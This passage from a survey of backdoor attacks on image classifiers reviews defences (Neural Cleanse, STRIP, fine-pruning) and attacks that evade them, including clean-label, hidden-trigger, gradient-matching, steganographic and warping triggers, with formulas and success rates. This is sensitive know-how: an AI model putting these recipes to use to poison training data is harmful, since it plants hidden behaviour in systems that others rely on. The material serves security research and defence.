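The median size is 62 and the median distance is 6, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 6 ≈ 8.9. Class 5 has an index of 50 / 8.9 ≈ 5.6 and is clearly an outlier. Using the mean and standard deviation would give it an index of only 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. But if the mask for class 5 had a size of 46, its index would be 1.8, and the defender would miss it even though it would still be the smallest of the ten.

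Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method and got two from the researchers behind the Trojaning Attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face model and one class in another model. Searching every class of that face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

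The reconstructed triggers for the BadNets models were in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. For the two Trojaning Attack models, the reconstructed triggers were in different places and much smaller than the real ones. One had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. Wang and colleagues could still use the reconstructed triggers to repair the models. They trained each model for one pass on a small sample of its data, with the reconstructed trigger added to some of the clean images and the correct labels kept. This lowered the ASR of the real triggers to 6.7% or less in all six models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points.

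The paper also tested attacks designed to defeat its detection method. Giving every pixel of the patch a random colour didn't help the attacker, but making the patch bigger did. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, detection failed once the patch was larger than 14 × 14, about 19% of the image. Planting backdoors for many classes at once also hindered detection, because small masks were no longer unusual. On the traffic-sign model, the anomaly test became unreliable with more than 8 of the 43 classes infected, although the search still found a trigger for each one. When an attacker used several triggers for one class, each run found only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine triggers in the experiment to below 5%.

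### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives while the model is in use. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. The method exploits the fact that a good trigger works on any image. If the defender blends a photograph of a dog with one of a ship, an ordinary model's prediction changes or becomes uncertain. But if the dog photograph carries a trigger, a backdoored model should still confidently predict the target class.

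For each new input, the defender makes N copies and blends each with a different clean image. For copy n, the model gives class i a probability yᵢ, and the entropy of that prediction is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.

This is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 when it divides it equally among ten. The score for the input is the average over the copies,

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ,

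and a low score suggests a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula never compares one copy's prediction with another's. If a model confidently gave a different class for every blend, H would be zero, the same as for a perfect trigger. The method works because blending usually makes a model unsure. Digits may be harder for this reason. Clean inputs had an average H of about 0.2 on MNIST, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10.

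The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, clean inputs had an average H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, rejecting every input with H below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27 wrongly rejects about 1% of clean inputs.

With thresholds set this way, Gao and colleagues missed none of the triggered inputs in four of five experiments. In the fifth, with a square trigger on digits, they missed 1.85%. The average miss rate was below 1%, although they say the rate was below 1% in every experiment. On traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough, and checking them added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

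STRIP handles some attacks that Neural Cleanse doesn't. It detected a faint Hello Kitty covering the whole image, and it also detected ten triggers with ten different targets. It fails if the trigger works only on images from certain classes, because most of the clean images used for blending then interfere with the trigger. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked on 98% of images from seven source classes but on fewer than 20% from the two other classes they tested. Clean and triggered inputs still had different score distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to know how to use that difference.

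They also tried an attack aimed at STRIP, in which the poisoned data trained the model to make uncertain predictions on blended triggered images. The scores for clean and triggered inputs became similar, while the ASR stayed at 99.95%. However, every clean input scored above 3.0, close to the maximum, and a defender who checked the clean scores before setting a threshold would have noticed this.

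### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found that some neurons in their BadNets models were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this finding to build a defence. The defender has a finished model, some clean images and enough computing power for a short training run, and doesn't have to know whether the model has a backdoor.

The method first runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. The defender removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit. They then fine-tune the smaller network on clean images.

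Liu and colleagues found that each half of the method fails on its own. Pruning alone worked well on the original attacks. With a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, it reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same channels that handle clean inputs, leaving the idle ones as decoys. Lowering the ASR on speech to 13% then cost 55% in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness, because clean images don't activate the idle channels and training on them therefore leaves the weights of those channels almost unchanged. Doing both covers both cases:

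| Task and attack | ASR with no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

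Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and rose on the traffic signs. The ASRs that remain for traffic signs are partly due to Liu and colleagues counting any wrong answer on a triggered sign as a success in that attack, not just one chosen class.

Wang and colleagues had less success. They report that fine-pruning quickly damaged the accuracy of their own traffic-sign model. Fine-tuning on clean images left all four of their BadNets backdoors with ASRs above 93%, including two in face-recognition models, where Liu and colleagues had reached 0%. The amount of training may explain part of this difference, since Wang and colleagues made a single pass over the data, usually a 10% sample, while Liu and colleagues continued until the model stopped improving.

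### What the five defences assume

| Defence | The defender needs | Conditions for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a limit on the amount of poison | Poisoned features are far from clean ones in one direction |
| Activation clustering | The training data | Poisoned features form their own group, smaller than the clean one |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and clean images | One small trigger works on every image, and few classes are targets |
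| STRIP | The model's outputs and clean images | The trigger works on every image and survives blending |
| Fine-pruning | The model, clean images and some training | The backdoor uses channels that are idle on clean images or that fine-tuning changes |

These conditions describe the patch attacks of 2017 fairly well, but an attacker doesn't have to meet them. Neural Cleanse depends most on the trigger being small, because it measures size by the number of pixels replaced. A faint change to every pixel can be hard to see and still need a large mask. Neural Cleanse and STRIP also assume that the same trigger works on every image. Later attacks warped the image or gave each input its own pattern, so there was no single patch for the search to find.

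Only Neural Cleanse needs most classes to be free of backdoors. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack with a different trigger for every class, which lets the attacker choose the target class when using the model. In principle, this leaves no unusual class for an outlier test to find. Pruning idle channels didn't remove the backdoor, because clean accuracy fell faster than the attack success rate.

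Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on the features of poisoned images being separate from those of clean ones. Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would find it hard to prevent this separation. The attacker would have to give the poisoned images features like those of the target class, in a network whose design and training the attacker doesn't control, and still create a backdoor that works on new images.

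In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) built poisoned images that look like the target class and have correct labels, but whose features resemble those of triggered images from another class. Spectral signatures missed most of these images. Saha and colleagues had an advantage that Chen and colleagues had ruled out, because their victim fine-tuned a public pre-trained network whose features they used to design the poison.

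## Poisoned images with correct labels (2018 to 2022)

The mislabelled images in a BadNets attack are easy to spot by eye, and even a crude filter finds some of them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry made this their main objection to the earlier attacks in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, and tested it in a later version of the paper, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, of which 100 had a trigger and a wrong label. A high loss means the classifier gives the label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Those 20 were only a fifth of the poisoned images, but a defender who saw a few frogs labelled "truck", all with the same square in the corner, would know what to search for.

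A clean-label attack avoids this problem, but the difficulty is getting the model to learn the trigger at all.

### Why a stamp on correct images fails

Suppose the target label is "bird" and the attacker stamps a square on a quarter of the bird photographs. The model can still recognise these birds by their beaks and feathers. Images that the model gets wrong change its weights most, so once it classifies a stamped bird correctly from the bird itself, that image has little further effect and does little to teach the model to use the square. If the attacker instead stamps a frog and labels it "bird", the square is the only thing in the picture that predicts the label.

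In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, stamping 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class without changing their labels gave an ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, 75 images were enough. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested the BadNets patch on 25 images and measured an ASR of 88.12% with wrong labels and 2.60% with correct ones. They found that a plain stamp works on correctly labelled images only at extreme rates, such as 70% of the class.

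### Making natural features harder to learn

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried two ways of slightly damaging the natural features before adding the trigger, so that the model would have to rely on the trigger.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns lists of numbers into realistic images. The attacker finds a list that reproduces the bird photograph and another that reproduces an image from a different class, then generates the image a fifth of the way from the first to the second. The other way uses adversarial perturbations, which attackers normally apply to test images. Given a separately trained classifier g and a photograph x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

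loss(g(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 300.

An L2 distance of 300 is a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A person still sees a bird, but the image is no longer easy for the classifier to recognise.

With these perturbations, 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes, with no apparent loss of clean accuracy. The GAN images worked less well. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because they are blurry. A model can fit a blurry image with only a weak link between trigger and label, and the clear features of a real test photograph then override that link. An adversarial image contains features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a response to the trigger that can override them. Two other results fit this explanation. Adding a little random noise to the images before the trigger made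 the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker. The trained model's loss on the poisoned images was also low with the trigger and high without it.

The attacker needs a suitable classifier g, which in the main experiments was trained on the same kind of data as the victim's model. The attack was weaker when g had a different architecture and was trained on another dataset with the same ten classes, but it still worked much better than a plain stamp.

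### Faint in training, strong at test time

A black-and-white square in the corner of every poisoned image is easy to notice, even when the labels are correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry therefore made the trigger fainter by raising or lowering the pixel values by a fixed amount, as little as 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, instead of replacing them. For the "dog" class, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough with the fainter triggers, but 300 were, which is 6% of the class and 0.6% of the training set. With 300 images, a change of 64 worked better than 16 and about as well as 255.

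Data augmentation was a bigger problem. Random flips and crops of two pixels made a trigger in one corner almost useless. But with mirrored copies of the pattern in all four corners, augmentation increased the attack success rate. The paper conjectures that augmentation makes the images harder to classify, which encourages the model to depend on the trigger.

Like Chen and colleagues in 2017, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried a stronger trigger at test time than in training. A visible trigger may go unnoticed at test time because a deployed model often has to respond before anyone has looked at the input. Whenever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength pattern raised it to nearly 100%. An ASR for a faint trigger is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger's strength both in training and at test time.

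Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the natural features alone and poisoned a much larger share of the class. They add a signal v to the whole image. For traffic signs it is a sine wave,

v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2πjf / m),

where i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns, f the number of waves across the image and Δ the strength. With f = 6 and Δ = 20, this produces faint vertical stripes. For handwritten digits they used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which brightens gradually from left to right. A ramp is easy for a network to pick up against the plain dark background of a digit, but it gets lost in a textured photograph.

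They trained the digit model with a ramp of strength 30 and varied the strength at test time. With the digit 4 as the target, the ASRs were:

| Share of the class poisoned | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| 30% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |

Some digits were easier targets, and the digit 2 reached 77% in the weakest setting. The attack quickly stopped working when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. Since each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, poisoning 20% to 40% of a class means poisoning roughly 2% to 4% of the training set.

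In the traffic-sign experiment, Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, about 200 images out of 16,000, with a sine wave of strength 20. Depending on the target, the ASR was 26% to 73% at the weakest test strength and 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's success because they average only the seven classes on which it worked best, out of 15 possible ones. Barni and colleagues call the wave almost invisible, but its peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 25 dB, which by that measure makes it a bigger change than a 3 × 3 patch that shifts every value by 128 (26.5 dB).

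Controlling a fifth of a class may also be unrealistic for someone who can only put images on the web. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class. The largest source of dog pictures supplied 14, and no source supplied more than nine for any other class.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

The hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues, which largely evaded spectral signatures, also defeats inspection by eye, because the trigger never appears in the training data. The victim retrains only the final layer of a public network. Let h(x) be the features that the rest of the network computes for an image x, b a photograph from the target class, and s a photograph from another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. The attacker looks for an image z that minimises

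‖h(z) − h(s)‖², subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < 16.

Because z has b's label but features like those of s, the final layer has to move its class boundary to put z on the target side. This also puts many triggered source images on that side.

One such image would work for only one photograph and one trigger position, so Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. At every step, they draw new source photographs, paste the trigger at random positions, and pair each poisoned image with a triggered photograph that has similar features.

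Most of their experiments used only two classes, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added 100 poisoned images to a training set of 800 clean images from each of the two classes, a poisoning rate of about 6%. The trigger covered less than 2% of a test image. The poisoned model classified 43.7% of triggered source images correctly, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class, so the ASR was about 56%. The same number of visibly stamped and mislabelled images lowered accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. The ASR was about 82% on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but that attack used 800 poisoned images, about a fifth of the training data.

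More classes make the attack harder. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images (a rate of about 2%), the ASR was 69.3% for triggered images from one chosen source class and 30.7% for images from any class. The attack is also weaker when the victim retrains earlier layers. In a version built on features from an earlier layer, the model's accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when they retrained the last three.

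### Retests under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues' unified benchmark, first released in 2020, tested both approaches under the same conditions. Their reproduction of the hidden-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 69% in roughly its original set-up. The ASR fell to 11% with routine data augmentation, to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more common network, and to 2% when the attacker had also built the poison on a different network from the victim's. In the standard benchmark, where the victim trains from scratch, the attack succeeded in 0% to 4% of trials, depending on the network. The label-consistent attack did no better there, although it had succeeded in 86% of trials in roughly its original set-up.

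The hidden-trigger result makes sense, because a victim who trains from scratch doesn't have the fixed features that the poison was designed to match. The label-consistent result is harder to interpret. Adding normalisation and augmentation to that attack's original set-up reduced its success to 1%, but the reproduction used a patch in only one corner. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* had already reported that such a patch fails under augmentation and that placing it in all four corners solves the problem. The retest therefore mostly confirmed a known failure and did not test the remedy. Separately, lowering the limit on the perturbations from 16 to 8 reduced the attack's success to 10%, even without augmentation.

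### Matching gradients

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) also keeps the trigger out of the training data, but its attack works on models trained from scratch. Ideally, the attacker would find the small changes to the training images that produce the most effective backdoor after training. Computing them exactly would require backpropagating through the victim's whole training run, which is not feasible for a deep network.

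Souri and colleagues instead match gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to change a loss fastest, and training repeatedly moves them the opposite way to reduce it. Let g_adv be the gradient for triggered source images with the target label, as in an ordinary mislabelled attack, and g_poison the gradient for the altered, correctly labelled images. The attacker adjusts the altered images to minimise

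1 − (g_poison · g_adv) / (‖g_poison‖ ‖g_adv‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. A training step that helps the model learn the correctly labelled images then also teaches it the backdoor.

Gradients change as the weights do, so poison designed for one set of weights may stop working as training continues. Souri and colleagues retrained their own model several times on the poisoned data while making the poison. They also chose the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these affect training most. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the ASR was 34% without either step, 59% with retraining, 63% with selection and 85% with both.

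| CIFAR-10 images poisoned | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% |

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave ASRs of 44% and 41% on two networks, and clean accuracy fell by about two and three points. All of these figures are for one source class and an L-infinity limit of 16. With a limit of 8, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37% even with 500 poisoned images. The ASR also fell when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture, to about 30% for poison made on a single network and 54% for poison made on a mixture of other networks. Results varied widely between pairs of classes.

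Souri and colleagues tested several early detectors on the CIFAR-10 attack. Neural Cleanse never flagged the target class, perhaps because this trigger only has to work on images from one class. STRIP left the ASR at 63%. Activation clustering reduced it to 15%, but clean accuracy fell to 72%. They conclude that the defences that weaken the attack reduce accuracy too much, but this is less true of spectral signatures, which lowered the ASR to 37% while losing about two points of accuracy.

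### A trigger made from the target class

Most of these attacks require data from classes other than the target, which a contributor may not have. For example, someone who uploads photographs of their own face to a recognition system doesn't know who else will be in it. Narcissus needs only training data from the target class and public images of the same general kind.

The earlier attacks used an arbitrary trigger, but Zeng and colleagues compute one that reinforces the target class. Given a substitute model g and the attacker's images x from the target class t, the trigger is the pattern δ that minimises

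Σ loss(g(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16.

In effect, δ makes a bird look even more like a bird to the model. The victim's network learns the pattern easily because it reinforces the natural features of the class. To get g, the attacker trains a model on public images of other classes and briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. The attacker then adds δ to a few target-class training images. At test time, the attacker adds three times δ, which changes each pixel value by up to 48.

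| Dataset | Images poisoned | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 people) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% |

The last two attacks have poisoning rates similar to the first, but these rates don't show how much of the target class is poisoned. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so 50 poisoned images make up 10% of the target class. On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images make up 0.5%.

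Zeng and colleagues also ran the older attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 images, and Souri and colleagues had earlier compared three attacks using 500. Both teams trained from scratch with a limit of 16 on the poison:

| Attack | ASR with 500 images (Souri and colleagues) | ASR with 25 images (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Hidden-trigger | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 80.5% | 6.0% |
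| Narcissus | not tested | 97.4% |

In both comparisons, the team that ran the tests had designed the winning attack. The 25-image test also used far fewer images than the label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent were known to need. But the two older attacks also did badly with 500 images, in line with Schwarzschild and colleagues' results.

A Narcissus trigger is built much like a universal adversarial perturbation, which fools unpoisoned models, so some of the trigger's success might not come from a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 0.44% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on clean data. If that figure is for the same trigger, the trigger has almost no effect on a model that hasn't trained on it.

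*Wicked Oddities* reports that this kind of attacker can also raise the attack success rate by choosing which target-class images to poison, again without access to the other classes or the victim's model.

Zeng and colleagues report that neither Neural Cleanse nor fine-pruning reliably stopped Narcissus. They argue that the trigger is as durable as the natural features of the class, so trying to remove it will damage clean accuracy first. However, a simple filter could identify the original trigger by its strong high-frequency traces.

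## Invisible triggers (2018 to 2022)

While some researchers were finding ways to keep the labels correct, others tried to make the trigger hard to notice. The blended noise of 2017 was an early attempt, but its pattern was arbitrary, and a network needed many poisoned images or a strong blend to learn it. Newer attacks compute a faint pattern that is easy to learn, generate a new pattern for each image, warp the image, or change its frequencies. Besides being hard to see, many of them violate the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse, STRIP and the other early detectors.

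### One faint pattern for every image

In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) add the same small perturbation v to every poisoned image, so T(x) = x + v. In most of their experiments, no pixel value changes by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They test two kinds of perturbation.

The static mask divides the image into small blocks and raises one pixel in each block by a fixed amount. With blocks of 2 × 2, this changes a quarter of the pixels. To build the adaptive mask, the attacker takes images from one source class and finds the smallest change that would push each of them over a trained model's boundary into the target class. The attacker adds these changes together, trimming the total whenever it exceeds the limit. The finished mask only has to move images towards the target class, even if it can't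 fool the model by itself, because training on mislabelled images that carry the mask teaches the model to associate it with that class.

An attacker who knows neither the victim's data nor model can compute the mask on a substitute. Liao and colleagues tested this case on traffic signs with 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8% of the training set. The adaptive mask had an ASR of 90.6%, averaged over five pairs of source and target classes, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The static mask reached only 48.0%. When the attacker could poison the victim's own training images, the static mask's ASR was higher but erratic, at 72% for 4,000 images, 63% for 6,000 and 93% for 8,000. Five pairs are probably too few to give a reliable average for the static mask.

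Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to detecting either mask, because each mask changes at least a quarter of the pixels and only has to work on one source class.

Liao and colleagues tried to destroy the masks before the image reached the model. Blurring reduced the adaptive mask's ASR by 34.6% but hardly affected the static mask's. Random noise of up to 20 per pixel had little effect on either, although the masks changed pixels by at most 6 and 10 in this test.

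*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) instead hides text in the image using steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside an ordinary file. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and changing the last one barely alters the colour. For example, 138 is 10001010 in binary, and changing its last digit to 1 gives 139. The attacker writes the same text, such as "Apple" repeated many times, into these last digits in every poisoned image.

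A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the last bits of those values can hold 384 characters of eight bits each. Longer texts continue into the second-last bits. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a network needed 300 passes over the data to learn a 200-character text but only 11 to learn a 600-character one. The longer text changes a colour value by at most 3. The attacker retrains an existing model and can make as many passes as necessary, whereas someone who only contributes data can't control the number of passes.

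Their second method adapts the Trojaning Attack, which built a patch to excite a chosen neuron. The attacker starts from random noise α₀ and picks the neuron in the last hidden layer with the largest weight for the target class. If A(α) is this neuron's output for a pattern α, the attacker minimises

θ · |A(α) − 10 · A(α₀)| + λ · ‖α‖ₚ.

The first term drives the neuron's output to ten times its starting value. The second keeps the pattern small, as measured by the L2, L-infinity or L0 norm (L0 counts the changed pixels). The weights θ and λ balance the two terms. Because the model already responds strongly to the finished pattern, two or three passes of retraining are enough to plant the backdoor.

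### A different pattern for each image

However faint it is, a fixed pattern gives a defender one thing to reconstruct. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second network, called a generator, together with the backdoored model, so that the generator learned to produce a variety of effective triggers. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, object that these triggers still don't depend on the image that carries them. Their own generator g takes an image x and returns a pattern for that image alone, which the attacker applies through a mask m:

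T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · g(x).

Without further constraints, the generator would settle on one pattern for everything. Nguyen and Tran therefore add a diversity loss,

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

which is large when two different images x and x′ receive similar patterns. They also train the classifier on images that carry a pattern made for some other image, with correct labels, so that it learns to ignore a mismatched trigger. This mostly works. The classifier correctly labels 88.2% of CIFAR-10 test images that carry another image's trigger, compared with 94.7% of images without any trigger.

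Neural Cleanse found no suspiciously small patch in these models. Fine-pruning also failed, because as Nguyen and Tran removed neurons, clean accuracy never stayed well above the attack success rate. But the training objective does not require the pattern to be faint, so the attack protects the trigger more from reconstruction than from a person looking at the image.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) sought both kinds of protection in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. Their attack, usually called ISSBA, again hides text in images, but uses a neural network to do it. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a similar-looking image with the string hidden in it. It is trained together with a decoder that recovers the string, so that it learns to make changes the decoder can read but people are unlikely to notice. The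 attacker then runs the encoder on some of the training images and gives them the target label. The pixel changes vary with the image even though the string is always the same.

These changes aren't small by the usual measures. ISSBA's PSNR on ImageNet photographs was 27.2 dB, or a root-mean-square change of about 11 per pixel value. An opaque white square in the corner had a PSNR of 25.6 dB (a change of about 13), and the same square blended in at 10% had 45.8 dB (about 1.3). Li and colleagues argue that their images still look natural, while the faint square is obvious against a dark background. Their claim is plausible, since PSNR ignores where a change is, but it rests on their own inspection of examples.

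They also tested whether the triggers are specific to each image by adding the change computed for one test image to another. The ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on photographs of faces, perhaps because aligned faces are so alike. A trigger from one face image therefore works on nearly any other, so a detector that looks for a shared trigger might still work against the face model. Both models also assigned almost 100% of random noise images to the target class once the encoder had added triggers to them, so the backdoor depends very little on the original image.

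The early defences did badly against ISSBA. After Li and colleagues pruned 20% of the neurons in one layer, ISSBA's ASR was still above 95%, while the blended square's was below 10%. Spectral signatures gave high outlier scores to clean images. However, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports an effective defence based on how strongly pairs of features occur together inside the network.

### Bending the image

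People notice a foreign pattern in a picture more readily than a slight distortion of it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used this to build a trigger that adds nothing to the image and only moves its contents. If p is a position in the image and M(p) a small displacement, the triggered image is

T(x)(p) = x(p + M(p)).

The attacker makes the displacement field M by drawing random displacements for a coarse grid of points, rescaling them to a chosen strength, and interpolating smoothly between them. Where p + M(p) falls between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels. The same field warps every image, but the pixel changes differ because moving an edge alters many values, while moving a patch of clear sky alters almost none.

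At first, Neural Cleanse detected these models. The networks had learned the traces that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse could imitate those traces with a few scattered dots. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by training on examples that make the shortcut fail. They warped 10% of the training images with M and gave them the target label, then warped another 20% with M plus random displacements and kept their correct labels. Assigning every warped image to the target class would be wrong for two thirds of them, so the network had to learn to recognise M itself.

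With the extra images, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below its threshold on all four datasets, and the reconstructed patterns looked like those for a clean model. But according to the formula in *WaNet*, the random displacements are independent at each pixel, so the distortion in these images is jagged, unlike the smooth warp M. The network learned to distinguish M from a disturbed version of M, but it is less certain whether it would also ignore a different smooth warp.

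STRIP failed because blending a second photograph into a warped one destroys the warp, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as they are for clean inputs. The spectral signature scores of clean and warped images overlapped completely.

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could spot the trigger, which few of these papers do. They explained each attack to 40 participants and asked them to sort 50 traffic-sign images, half of them triggered. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for four older attacks. They still recognised the other 61.4%, and wrongly flagged only 17.4% of the clean signs. Someone who knows what to look for can often see the trigger, for instance in a round sign that isn't quite round. The attack also worked on 96% of 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone.

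BppAttack changes colours instead of positions. Wang and colleagues, in their work on visible semantic triggers, describe it as an attack based on colour quantisation, which means rounding colours to a smaller set. With b binary digits per colour value, a simple version of the rounding is

T(v) = round(v · (2ᵇ − 1) / 255) · 255 / (2ᵇ − 1).

For b = 5, the 32 levels are about 8 apart, so no value moves by more than about 4. Each change depends on the original value, so, as with a warp, there is no fixed pattern to subtract or reconstruct.

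### Poisoned data or control of training

Wang and colleagues list ISSBA, WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack as baselines, but their success rates are not directly comparable because the attacks assume attackers with very different powers.

| Attack | The attacker controls | Share of training images altered | Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | Data | 10% | ImageNet, 200 classes | 85.5% | 99.5% |
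| ISSBA | Data | 10% | Faces of 100 people | 96.5% | 100% |
| Input-aware | Training | about 20% | CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% |
| Input-aware | Training | about 20% | Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% |
| WaNet | Training | about 30% | CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% |
| WaNet | Training | about 30% | Traffic signs | 98.97% | 98.78% |

The shares for the last two attacks include the altered images with correct labels. Models poisoned with ISSBA had a clean accuracy 0.3 points below that of an unpoisoned model on ImageNet and 0.8 points below on faces. The ASR was above 95% even with 2% of the images poisoned, a more realistic share for someone who contributes data.

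Li and colleagues, who designed ISSBA, criticise the input-aware attack for needing control of the training loss, which they say greatly reduces the threat in practice. The attacker has to train the classifier because the generator and the classifier learn together. It is less clear that WaNet needs this control. Its altered images are ordinary files that a contributor could in principle submit, but they would have to make up nearly a third of the victim's training set. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker fully controls training in both attacks.

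The difference also determines which defences matter. Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the poisoned images, which the customer never sees in an attack like WaNet. An attacker who only supplies data has to evade both defences, and can't adjust the training as WaNet does to hide from Neural Cleanse.

### Traces in the spectrum

A defender can also look for poisoned images in the frequency domain, where a change may be obvious even if it is hard to see in the picture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel f with M × N pixels, it computes

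F(u, v) = c(u) · c(v) · Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) · cos[(i + ½)πu / M] · cos[(j + ½)πv / N],

where c(u) and c(v) are scaling constants. The coefficient F(u, v) gives the strength of a wave pattern with u half-waves down the image and v half-waves across it. Small values of u and v describe gradual changes in brightness, and large ones describe edges and fine texture. The inverse transform recovers the image exactly. Changing a single coefficient changes nearly the whole picture, but only slightly. On a 32 × 32 image, adding 64 to one coefficient with u and v above zero moves no pixel value by more than 4.

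Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so most of its energy is in the low frequencies and almost none is in the highest. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that the triggers of the time add high frequencies. A pasted patch has sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and the computed patterns of Li, Xue and colleagues consist largely of high frequencies. Because the discrete cosine transform (DCT) is linear, the spectrum of the poisoned image is the sum of the photograph's spectrum and the trigger's.

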